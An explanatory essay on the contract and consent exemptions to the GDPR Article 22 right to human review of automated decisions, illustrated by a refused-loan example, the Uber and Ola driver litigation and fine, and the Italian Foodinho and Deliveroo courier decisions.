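# Consent and contract exemptions to the right to human review of automated decisions

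## The right to human review and its exemptions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has restricted decisions that software alone makes about people. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant consequences for someone, a human normally has to take part before it takes effect. The exemptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exemptions, the person can still ask for human review, usually after the software has decided.

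Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in an early legal analysis titled *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, thought the article looked stronger than the rule it replaced, but questioned whether it would have much practical effect on automated profiling. The exemptions are an obvious possible reason, but the right can also fail in other ways, as the example of a refused loan can show.

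### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. She enters her income, rent and employer, and the bank's software calculates a credit score and rejects her application within a few seconds. No employee has seen the application. The bank is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process her data and is therefore responsible for the decision.

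GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces Article 22(1), which gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", but only if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions. A German legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, defines a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world and involves at least some evaluation of the person. A loan refusal based on a credit score easily meets this definition. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which Privacy Laws & Business (2025) summarises, that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

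To show which decisions are solely automated, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) use almost this case. The Working Party was the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection regulators before the European Data Protection Board took over. The guidelines contrast a loan that a human grants or refuses with the help of a machine-made profile with a loan that an algorithm grants or refuses, sending the answer straight to the applicant. Article 22 covers only the second. A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data. The German commentary adds that the employee must have some room for judgement and must actually use it. If employees nearly always adopt the software's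 proposal, that is a sign of rubber-stamping, though not proof. "Meaningful review" is therefore review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, supports the applicant's claim that the effect is significant, because it gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as a typical example. The German commentary accepts this example but reports a prevailing view that refusing to make a contract generally leaves a person's legal position unchanged. A refusal then counts as significant only if it affects the person as seriously as a legal effect would, for instance because the contract meets a basic need or the person has no reasonable alternative. A refused mortgage and a refused instalment plan for a television might therefore be treated differently. On the commentary's reading, Article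 22 would not apply if the software had approved the loan exactly as the applicant requested it.

So the refusal falls under Article 22, and the bank needs an exemption. Article 22(2) has three:

- **Contract exemption**, point (a): the decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the person and the controller.
- **Legal exemption**, point (b): an EU or national law that binds the controller authorises the decision, and that law also lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
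- **Consent exemption**, point (c): the decision rests on the person's explicit consent.

The bank will probably rely on the contract exemption. It might also argue that the applicant consented by ticking a box, but the German commentary sets strict conditions for consent. She must agree specifically to full automation, and her consent is not free if she had to accept the automated procedure to get the service. The bank can therefore use the consent exemption only if it also offered a human alternative and she turned it down. If she later withdraws her consent, the bank's refusal still stands, but according to the commentary the bank should treat the withdrawal as a challenge to that refusal.

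If the bank has an exemption, Article 22(3) still requires it to provide "safeguards" that let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. According to the commentary, she cannot waive these rights. In the Working Party's credit example, the lender explains the main factors behind the refusal and gives the applicant contact details for requesting reconsideration. Recital 71 also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but the article itself does not, and the commentary denies that the GDPR contains any general duty to give reasons.

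Under Article 22(4), meeting one of the three exemptions is not enough if a decision is based on "special categories" of data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. The controller also needs either the person's explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases must have suitable protective measures in place. If the bank's model used health data, the contract exemption alone would not justify the refusal. The commentary extends this condition to the whole data set where sensitive and ordinary data are too entangled to separate.

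### A human before, or a human on request

Without an exemption, the bank must have a person consider the applicant's score and make the decision before it refuses her (a "prior human decision"). Under the contract or consent exemption, the bank can use software to refuse her, and a person looks at the case only if she asks ("review on request"). The main effect of the two exemptions is to delay her right to a human until after the refusal and require her to invoke it.

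Even then, she gets only a review. The Working Party wrote that the reviewer must thoroughly assess the case, including anything new she submits. But the reviewer may uphold the refusal, and the German commentary stresses that a private lender remains free to decide whom it lends to.

The legal exemption works differently because Article 22(3) covers only contract and consent. A legislature that authorises automated decisions has to write its own safeguards, and Article 22 does not list human intervention among them. The Working Party seems to have wanted the same minimum safeguards here, though its guidelines cannot bind a parliament. Germany has used the exemption for certain decisions on insurance benefits. German law also permits fully automated administrative acts, but only where the authority has no discretion, so a hardship assessment, for example, needs an official. How much human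 review remains under this exemption depends on each statute.

All this assumes that Article 22(1) is a prohibition. It is worded as a right, and commentators have long disagreed about whether it binds a controller before anyone invokes it, as Djeffal's *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020) sets out. If the applicant had to invoke the right, she would have had no guarantee of human involvement before the refusal, and the exemptions would take little from her. The Working Party read the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. The EU's data protection bodies now attribute the same reading to the Court of Justice, and Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they want to keep it in a pending revision of the GDPR. The member states agreed their position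 on that revision in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). On that reading, the exemptions take away a protection she would otherwise have had. Below, "displacement" means the loss of a prior human decision, or of any meaningful review, because an exemption applies.

### Two readings of "necessary"

Whether the bank gets the contract exemption depends mostly on one word, which the GDPR does not define.

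On the strict reading, an automated decision is necessary only if no effective, less intrusive way of reaching the same goal exists. The Article 29 Working Party took this view and put the burden on the controller. The European Data Protection Board later took a similar view of a separate provision, Article 6(1)(b), which covers processing data for a contract. According to JD Supra's summary of the board's guidelines, processing is not necessary merely because the contract terms permit it or because it suits the company's business model. Banks employed loan officers long before they had scoring software, and many still do, so a bank that could have a loan officer review its refusals would have trouble meeting this test.

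Under the practical reading, the test is whether automation is a reasonable way to handle the volume. The same passage of the Working Party's guidelines supports this reading, because the regulators accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement "impractical or impossible". Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones before any human draws up a shortlist. A large online lender can make much the same argument.

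One can reconcile the two readings by treating volume as evidence under the strict test, because human reading is no longer an "effective" alternative at tens of thousands of applications. But the result then depends heavily on how the controller describes its goal. A loan officer can reach a sound decision on a loan, but only software can give an answer within ten seconds at three in the morning. The controller also partly determines how much each person must read. A bank that employs fewer loan officers has more applications for each of them, so a practical test with no limit on this would reward understaffing.

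The *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* commentary reaches a permissive result by different reasoning. It says "necessary" means indispensable, which sounds strict, but it applies the word to the decision and not to the automation. The question becomes whether the bank must decide on the applicant's creditworthiness to make a loan contract, which it must, and whether a human could have made that decision is irrelevant. But "the decision" in Article 22(2) refers back to Article 22(1), where it means a decision that software takes alone. If any decision that a contract calls for qualifies, nearly every automated refusal of a contract does too, and "necessary" hardly limits the exception, which seems odd for an exception to a prohibition.

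The choice of reading makes a large practical difference to refused applicants. The strict reading would require many lenders to have a person look at each case before refusing it, while under either permissive reading a person would normally review a mass-market credit decision only if the applicant asked.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The rule began without these exemptions. France's data protection act of 1978 barred administrative and private decisions that appraised human conduct based solely on an automatically produced profile. It barred courts from basing such decisions even partly on these profiles. The act followed a scandal over SAFARI, a plan to link the government's records on citizens through a single identifier. The legislators had also looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States. Djeffal quotes their worry about a "flight from responsibility in the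 face of the computer", which they saw mostly as a future danger.

The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, adopted the French idea, again without exceptions. In 1992, the European Parliament proposed an exception for people who had requested or consented to the automated assessment. The Commission rejected consent as grounds for an exception, and its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) instead included exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

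*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's explanation of how the contract exemption would apply to loans. A lender could approve an application on an automatic score alone, but if the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant, for example by withholding its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. If lenders had followed this example, the first version of the exemption could have kept human review before a refusal, without the applicant having to ask for it.

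The EU's 1995 directive was vaguer. Its Article 15 allowed automated decisions in the course of making or performing a contract if the person's request had been granted, or if there were "suitable measures" such as arrangements for putting one's point of view. Bygrave presumed that the person must be able to do so before any final decision. He also compared the right to a house of cards, because it depended on many conditions and failed if any one of them was not met. Belgium implemented the rule as a prohibition, while Norway implemented it as a right that people had to invoke. *The right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes the same split among the EU's member states.

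When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it brought consent back as an exception and for the first time named human intervention as an example of a safeguard. Parliament's much tougher 2014 text kept the exceptions for profiling, but added that profiling with significant effects must not rest solely or even predominantly on automated processing and must include a human assessment. A lender relying on a contract or consent would still have needed a human assessment. The final compromise of 2016 dropped this requirement but kept the word "necessary", which Parliament had added to the contract exemption. Neither the 1995 directive nor the Commission's draft had included that word in the exemption.

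The right to human review weakened in some ways and grew stronger in others. The exemptions grew from none to three, but the conditions on the contract exemption became stricter. The right to obtain human intervention also became a fixed minimum, whereas the old directive had offered people only a chance to give their views. However, the idea that a refusal should wait for human review disappeared.

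### Four ways to lose review

Suppose now that our applicant never gets a meaningful review. There are four possible reasons, and only one of them is, strictly, the exemption.

*The law does not apply.* This covers two different situations. If a loan officer really weighed an application and refused it, Article 22 does not apply because a human has already considered the case. If a decision's effect is too slight, Article 22 does not apply even when no human was involved, and the person has no right under it to demand one. Lawyers disagree about whether automated sifting of job applications falls into the second situation. The Working Party treated it as something that needs the contract exemption. The German commentary holds that it usually falls short of a significant effect, because it only prepares a later human choice. On either view, a candidate whom the software rejects sees no human,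 but on the German view the exemption is not the reason.

If the bank validly relies on contract or consent, the applicant loses the right to have a human make the initial decision, but she can still request human review afterwards. If the bank gives her no way to reach a person, the exemption still applies, but the bank breaches Article 22(3) by failing to provide the required safeguards. Under the legal exemption, her rights depend on the authorising law and may be weaker.

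Review on request helps only people who know about it and think it worth the trouble. The GDPR requires the bank to tell applicants that it makes solely automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Even so, an applicant who is refused may try another lender instead of asking for review. This is partly a result of the exemption, since without it she would not have needed to ask. A bank that automates decisions without a valid exemption can also benefit when applicants don't ask, but in that case the failure is one of enforcement.

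A reviewer may confirm an automated refusal without properly examining the case. If this happens before the bank issues the decision, the law treats the decision as solely automated and the bank still needs an exemption. If it happens after a request for review, the bank has failed to provide the human intervention it owes. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish either case from an honest review that reached the same result, because the reviewer is entitled to agree with the machine. An investigator would have to find out how long the reviewer spent on the file, what information was on the screen, and whether anyone in that job ever overturns a result.

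## Uber and Ola: drivers suspended by software

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took this problem to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Most of them drove in Britain and one in Portugal. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for fraud, and Uber responded that its staff had checked each case. Others wanted to know how the companies' systems allocated rides and set pay. The drivers lost most of their arguments in 2021 but won most of them on appeal in 2023. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software suspend drivers.

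The contract exemption plays little part in any of these cases, even though drivers work under a contract with the platform.

### The judgments of 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021, two against Uber and one against Ola. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that in two of them the drivers wanted evidence of how closely the companies' algorithms managed them, to help show that they were employees. They relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and requires the organisation to explain the logic of solely automated decisions. Uber and Ola therefore had to explain a system only if the court found that it fell under Article 22.

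The drivers showed that decisions were fully automated and significantly affected them for only one system, Ola's fare deductions. When Ola's software classed a ride as invalid, it imposed a financial penalty on the driver without any employee's involvement. The court found the effect significant because a deduction affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. It ordered the company to disclose the main criteria and their role, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier judgment in Europe recognising such a right to an explanation.

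The drivers lost their challenges to systems that may have mattered more to their income. Ola also kept an "earning profile" of each driver, ran a program called Guardian to detect irregularities, and assigned trips automatically. The court accepted that these systems had some influence on how drivers behaved, but held that the drivers had not proved a significant effect. It reached a similar conclusion about Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary from a foundation that collects information on labour law, reports that Ola did have to show drivers the personal data behind the earning profile, Guardian and a "fraud probability score". People have this right of access to their data whether or not Article 22 applies.

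The difference is probably due in part to what a driver can prove. A deduction is a specific amount taken for a specific ride. But a driver whom the matching system passes over never learns of the ride, and can hardly estimate the loss without the information the lawsuit is meant to obtain.

In the case about closed accounts, the court had to decide whether a human had made the decisions. According to the law firm De Clercq's summary, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The drivers did not contest this description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proved. The court therefore concluded that humans had made the decisions, that Article 22 did not apply, and that Uber owed the drivers no explanation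 of its algorithm. Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions, although the court had relied on Uber's description of what the team did.

The same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a claim that the ADCU filed in October 2020, also under Article 22. Uber did not appear, and the court ruled against it by default. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), Uber calls the judgment "automatic and not considered", blames the union's lawyers for not notifying it properly, and promises to contest it. Because nobody argued Uber's side, the judgment is poor evidence of how a court would treat human review or an exemption.

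### Why the appeal court rejected Uber's human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the three March cases, this time looking closely at what Uber's staff had done. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by a Serbian law firm, describes the cases of the four drivers who had lost their accounts. Uber had told each of them that it was closing the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Its fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to find suspicious behaviour. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the decision, and the protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output that might confirm or rule out fraud.

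The court held that Uber had closed three of the four accounts on the basis of automated processing alone, even though the team could keep an account open and had instructions to consider other evidence, which on paper comes close to meaningful review. It was not persuaded that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees, who worked in an office in Krakow, influenced the outcome. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made their qualifications and level of knowledge clear. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Uber case notes that the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make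 it permanent.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and the court found that the interview made it plausible that a human had really been involved. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led to the closure, while its messages to the other three had given no details. Uber described the same software, team and protocols for all four drivers, so the interview largely explains why the fourth driver lost and the other three won.

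Contact with the driver is an imperfect test of whether someone properly reviewed a decision. An employee can study a file carefully without calling the driver, or interview the driver after already making up their mind. But an interview leaves evidence that a court can check years later, which careful reading may not. Interviews are also useful in fraud cases because the driver may know something missing from the data, such as a road closure that explains a detour.

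The court held that Uber, which designed the process and kept the records, had given too little evidence that the employees in Krakow did more than click through cases without reading them. It did not establish that they had failed to read the cases. Uber had won on this point in 2021 because the drivers did not contest its account. After the appeal, Uber said that the court had failed to recognise its "meaningful human review", and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

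In the other two judgments, the court held that Article 22 covered several systems that the district court had excluded. It reasoned that Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, and so makes a series of decisions that together determine the driver's income. Drivers no longer had to show that any single fare or ride had much effect on them. Ola had to give meaningful information about how it used earning profiles and fraud probability scores to allocate work.

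The drivers won access to information. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), notes that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court limited this duty to solely automated decisions, although in 2020 the Austrian authority had ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš criticises the narrower reading because an algorithm can largely determine a decision that a person formally takes. That reading also means that a company with real human involvement avoids both Article 22 and the duty to explain, as Uber did with the driver it had interviewed.

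In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order to give two of the successful drivers an explanation, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had supplied more information about its staff's review but none about the automated part, and had again argued that the decisions were not automated at all. The judge thought it possible that Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

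### The fine of August 2026

The fine resulted from a complaint made in 2020 by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French supervisory authority, CNIL. The organisation added to its complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority, the AP, took the lead because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, and it began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The same complaint led to a fine of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and one of €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. The AP reached its decision on automated suspensions on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later.

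That decision covers two ways in which drivers lost access to their accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended accounts it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. It also monitored customer ratings. A low rating could lead to a temporary suspension and, the AP found, to a permanent one if the rating stayed low. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in both processes. The authorities considered the effect of even a temporary suspension significant, because drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

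These decisions differ somewhat from those the appeal court had judged. The court dealt with permanent closures for fraud, where Uber could at least point to two employees in Krakow as reviewers. CNIL's description of the fine mentions only temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, alongside temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. The AP therefore seems to have based the fine on its finding that nobody reviewed the decisions, rather than on the quality of a review.

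Uber disputes this for the permanent deactivations. Sterling reports the company's reply in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* for Reuters, which reviewed the decision. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions, including those for low ratings. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" automates these decisions, which would imply that it once did, but this may be a loose paraphrase. An appeal could settle the point if Uber can produce records of who reviewed the low-rating cases and when.

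Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If that year was typical, Uber would have deactivated roughly 600 drivers for low ratings over the whole period, but it may well not have been, because it was a pandemic year. Neither figure includes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, who were probably a much larger group, and the AP has not published a count of the drivers affected. The suspensions were usually brief, which could support an argument that they fell below the threshold of a significant effect, but the usual length is a poor guide to the longest waits.

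The size of the fine depends more on Uber's turnover than on the number of drivers. The trade publication PPC Land, citing the AP, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine roughly 1.85% of turnover. The legal maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023. The AP has not divided Uber's fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so the amount imposed for the lack of human review cannot be determined.

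The fine came roughly six years after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed its complaint in 2020. The investigation took five years and four months. According to the AP, the conduct ended in 2022, about four years before the fine, so the fine came too late to give any of the suspended drivers a human decision when it would have helped them most. Uber has appealed, and courts often reduce or overturn such fines. The EU's Platform Work Directive now also requires a human to decide suspensions of this kind.

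### The exemption that nobody tested

In these cases, the closest thing to the contract exemption was a promise in Ola's privacy policy. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola appeal quotes the company's promise not to use automated decision-making unless it was necessary for providing its services or "for the performance of a contract". The second ground echoes Article 22(2)(a), but the first is broader than anything in the article. The summary reports no ruling on either.

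The court could decide what Ola had to disclose without considering exemptions, because the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision applies whether or not an exemption makes the decision lawful. This leaves the legal position of Ola's fare deductions unclear. Gellert and colleagues inferred from the 2021 judgment that Ola would probably have to let drivers ask for human intervention. That would be enough if the contract exemption covered the deductions. Otherwise, an employee would have to approve each deduction before Ola made it.

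In the case of the closed accounts, the drivers argued that Uber had violated Article 22, and Uber could have responded by claiming an exemption. BDK Advokati reports that Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases and that the information requested was a trade secret, but does not mention the contract exemption.

It is still unknown whether Uber raised the contract exemption with the AP. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* pointed out in early September 2026, when the AP had not yet released the full decision, that the authority's announcement does not say. Neither CNIL's statement nor the Reuters report mentions an exemption. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the suspensions, in PPC Land's translation, that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". The contract exemption would have allowed Uber to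 suspend drivers first and offer review afterwards, so Verdier evidently thought it did not apply. But her remark does not show whether the AP rejected the exemption or never had to consider it.

Uber had good reasons not to claim the exemption. It would have had to accept, at least as a fallback, that software alone had made the decisions. It would then have owed the drivers an explanation of its fraud detection, which it was fighting to keep secret, and the safeguards in Article 22(3). Uber had told all four drivers that its decision was final, and the court saw no sign that it had let three of them give their side. By insisting that humans had decided, Uber could hope to avoid these duties.

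On the strict reading of "necessary", the exemption probably would not have covered the permanent deactivations anyway. A company that says two employees examine every fraud case can hardly argue that human examination is impractical. Uber's own figure for low ratings was 126 deactivations in a year across Europe, or about one every three days, which one employee could have reviewed. Temporary fraud suspensions are a harder case, because a platform has some reason to block an account at once if it suspects that the driver is cheating passengers, and there may be too many alerts for staff to read each one first. Even then, a suspended driver would have had the right to reach a person who could lift the block.

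On the public evidence, these drivers lacked adequate human review because of failures to comply with Article 22, not because of an exemption. In the fraud closures, the review was too weak, or Uber could not prove that it was adequate. In the suspensions that the AP punished, there was none. It took years of litigation and investigation to establish these failures.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a summons in a Dutch collective action brought in 2026, accuses Uber of breaching Article 22 through automated pay and ride allocation. The foundation is suing for drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom, who have completed at least one trip since December 2020. It asserts that Uber cannot rely on any exception to Article 22. No court has yet ruled on this, but the pending case may lead to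 a ruling. The foundation also presents the kind of evidence of harm that the drivers lacked in 2021. It commissioned a preliminary estimate from the consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

Uber would have a much better argument that automation is necessary for pricing and assigning rides than it had for closing accounts. Passengers expect a car within minutes, and human dispatchers could not price and assign every ride in several countries that quickly. A court that accepted this argument would still have to decide what human intervention means for a driver who objects to thousands of small decisions, each of which is over before anyone could review it.

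## Food couriers in Italy and the contract exemption

Italy's supervisory authority, Garante Privacy, has ruled on the contract exemption, which was not decided in the Dutch driver cases. In 2021, it accepted a claim by Foodinho, a subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, that the exemption covered the software that ranked the company's couriers and assigned them orders. The authority still fined Foodinho because it found no sign that couriers could obtain human intervention, give their view or contest a decision. It reached the same conclusion about Foodinho in 2024. Its 2021 decision against Deliveroo, another delivery platform, seems to follow the same pattern.

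### How a low score cost couriers work

Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) describes what inspectors found at the company's offices in July 2019. Couriers booked one-hour work slots through an app. Foodinho estimated how many couriers each slot would need and opened that many places. Its software gave every courier an "excellence score", and couriers with higher scores saw the calendar earlier. By the time a courier with a low score could book, the busiest hours might be full. The company kept some places for a second round of booking that did not depend on the score, but the authority noted that Foodinho had not said how many.

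Foodinho had changed the formula by the time inspectors returned in late 2022. The weights then varied by city.

| Component of the score | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Accepting orders and checking in on time | 35% | 5% (missed check-ins only) |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Ratings by restaurants and shops | 5% | none |
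| Number of orders delivered | 10% | 45% |

A Glovo document that the Spanish authority passed to its Italian counterpart describes some of the 2019 calculations. The high-demand component was min(1, *n*/60), where *n* was the number of orders a courier had delivered in high-demand hours over the previous 28 days. A courier with 30 such orders earned half of the 35 available points, and earning all 35 required about 15 orders a week. High-demand slots did not count if the courier had chosen fewer than five of them in seven days. Couriers also lost points if they rejected an order, took more than 30 seconds to accept it, handed it back or checked in late.

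Bad ratings lowered a courier's score, but good ones did not raise it. Each negative rating from a restaurant or shop in the last 50 orders apparently removed a fifth of the part of the score based on those ratings, so five reduced that part to zero.

A low score could also perpetuate itself, because couriers needed high-demand slots to raise their scores and good scores to get those slots. The Italian authority quoted a 2020 judgment against Glovo in which Spain's Supreme Court made much the same point. Once couriers had booked a slot and checked in, a second algorithm, called Jarvis, assigned them orders based on factors including their location, their vehicle and the delivery address.

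### An exemption accepted almost in passing

Foodinho argued that Article 22 did not apply because people had set the parameters of the score. It also denied that the score had a significant effect, saying it mattered only when more couriers wanted a slot than the company needed. Foodinho added that even if Article 22 did apply, the contract exemption covered the processing and couriers could already reach a human.

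The authority rejected the first two arguments. A manager who decides that customer ratings count for 15% of the score has not considered whether a particular courier should work on Saturday. The score also opened or closed slots to couriers, which affected their chances of earning anything.

The authority agreed with Foodinho that the contract exemption applied. It stated in a single clause that the processing was necessary to perform the contract, without defining "necessary" or considering alternatives. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the second Foodinho decision, adds only that the exemption followed from a contract for work carried out through the digital platform. This reasoning is close to the permissive readings of "necessary", because the company had chosen to organise the work through that platform.

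On the strict reading, Foodinho would have had to show that no less intrusive method could fill its slots. That would have been difficult, because its app already had a less intrusive method, the second booking round, which did not use the score. The company had a stronger case for Jarvis, since human dispatchers would struggle to match thousands of hot meals with nearby couriers. The authority applied the exemption to both systems without distinguishing between them.

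The authority had little reason to examine necessity more closely, because it could penalise the missing safeguards with or without a strict test. When Foodinho presented the exemption as a complete defence in the second case, the authority replied that it had never accused the company of lacking a legal basis, so the objection was irrelevant. The decisions are therefore weak precedents on necessity, although another platform could still cite them.

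Because of the exemption, no human had to consider a courier's case before a low score shut them out of a slot. The exemption did not excuse Foodinho from offering human review afterwards, and the company's failure to do so was a breach. If the authority had refused the exemption, Foodinho probably would not have hired people to allocate every shift, but it might have stopped using the score for bookings. That would have helped low-scoring couriers more than having a human read their scores.

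### Could couriers reach a human?

Foodinho told the authority in 2021 that couriers could get human intervention through a chat in the app, an email address and dedicated help desks. The inspection record partly supports this. The chat was for problems during a delivery, but couriers could ask about their score by email or at a help desk. They could see how each component contributed to the score, and staff could change the score by hand, for example after a courier complained about a bad rating.

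Garante Privacy found no evidence that Foodinho had set up these channels for challenging automated decisions, or that couriers knew they could use them that way. It also objected that the manual corrections covered only one of the many kinds of data behind the score. In 2019, all the ratings together made up 20% of the score. Foodinho described no comparable way to correct the data behind the other 80%, such as a missed check-in caused by a faulty phone.

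During the first case, Foodinho also told couriers, in the privacy notice on its website, that it made no automated decisions and created no profiles. A courier who believed this had no reason to ask for human review.

In its findings on Article 22, the authority did not cite any courier who had been refused a review. As in the Uber appeal, Foodinho lost largely because it could not document what its staff did. That seems fair, since it kept the emails and chats and could have produced examples of scores that its staff had corrected.

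The authority also faulted Foodinho for not regularly checking whether its algorithms were accurate and free of discriminatory effects, and for doing nothing to prevent customers from misusing ratings. It based these duties partly on Recital 71. They go beyond the three rights named in Article 22(3) and could help even couriers who never complain.

### The fines of 2021

Foodinho had to pay €2.6 million, change how it processed couriers' data and check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The fine also covered many other breaches, including excessive data collection and poor security. Giustizia Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* explains that the authority based the amount on the breach it considered most serious, that of the GDPR's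 basic principles. The decision therefore did not set a separate fine for the missing safeguards.

Garante Privacy issued its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) six weeks later. It fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in a case concerning about 8,000 couriers, as Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* reports. Deliveroo also used algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders, and had not explained them clearly enough. The authority ordered the company to explain the algorithms clearly and to check regularly that their results were correct, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*.

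Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists Article 22(3) among the provisions that Deliveroo breached. This suggests the authority again accepted an exemption, almost certainly the one for contracts.

A court in Bologna had already ruled on 31 December 2020 that Deliveroo's booking system was discriminatory. Nardocci (2021) describes this as the first such ruling by an Italian court and sees the authority as following the court's lead.

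### The same company, three years later

On 1 October 2022, Sebastian Galassi, a courier, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho. Two days later, the company's system sent his account a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it for failure to comply with its terms and conditions. An employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and the software then sent its standard text, as it did after every change of status. After newspapers reported the message, the authority opened a new investigation and inspected the company in December 2022 and in February, March and July 2023. Foodinho said human error was to blame, but the authority attributed the message to the design of the system.

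The inspectors found the revised score. The calendar now opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and high scorers again had priority. The software also rescaled each component against the other couriers in the same city. If values in the city ranged from 4 to 5 out of 5, it stretched that range to 0 to 5, so a courier with a 4 got zero. Couriers could therefore do good work and still be among the last to choose slots. Some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, according to Foodinho's own figures, although the company maintained that couriers were free to choose their slots.

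Foodinho submitted an expert report to prove human supervision. The report found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. Garante Privacy replied that these were changes to existing scores and to the number of places in a slot, and did not show that people assigned the scores. It also considered 198 far too few for a company with thousands of couriers. The low number alone is weak evidence of poor supervision, because a good reviewer of an accurate system would change few results. Foodinho's failure to show how many scores its staff had examined is more serious.

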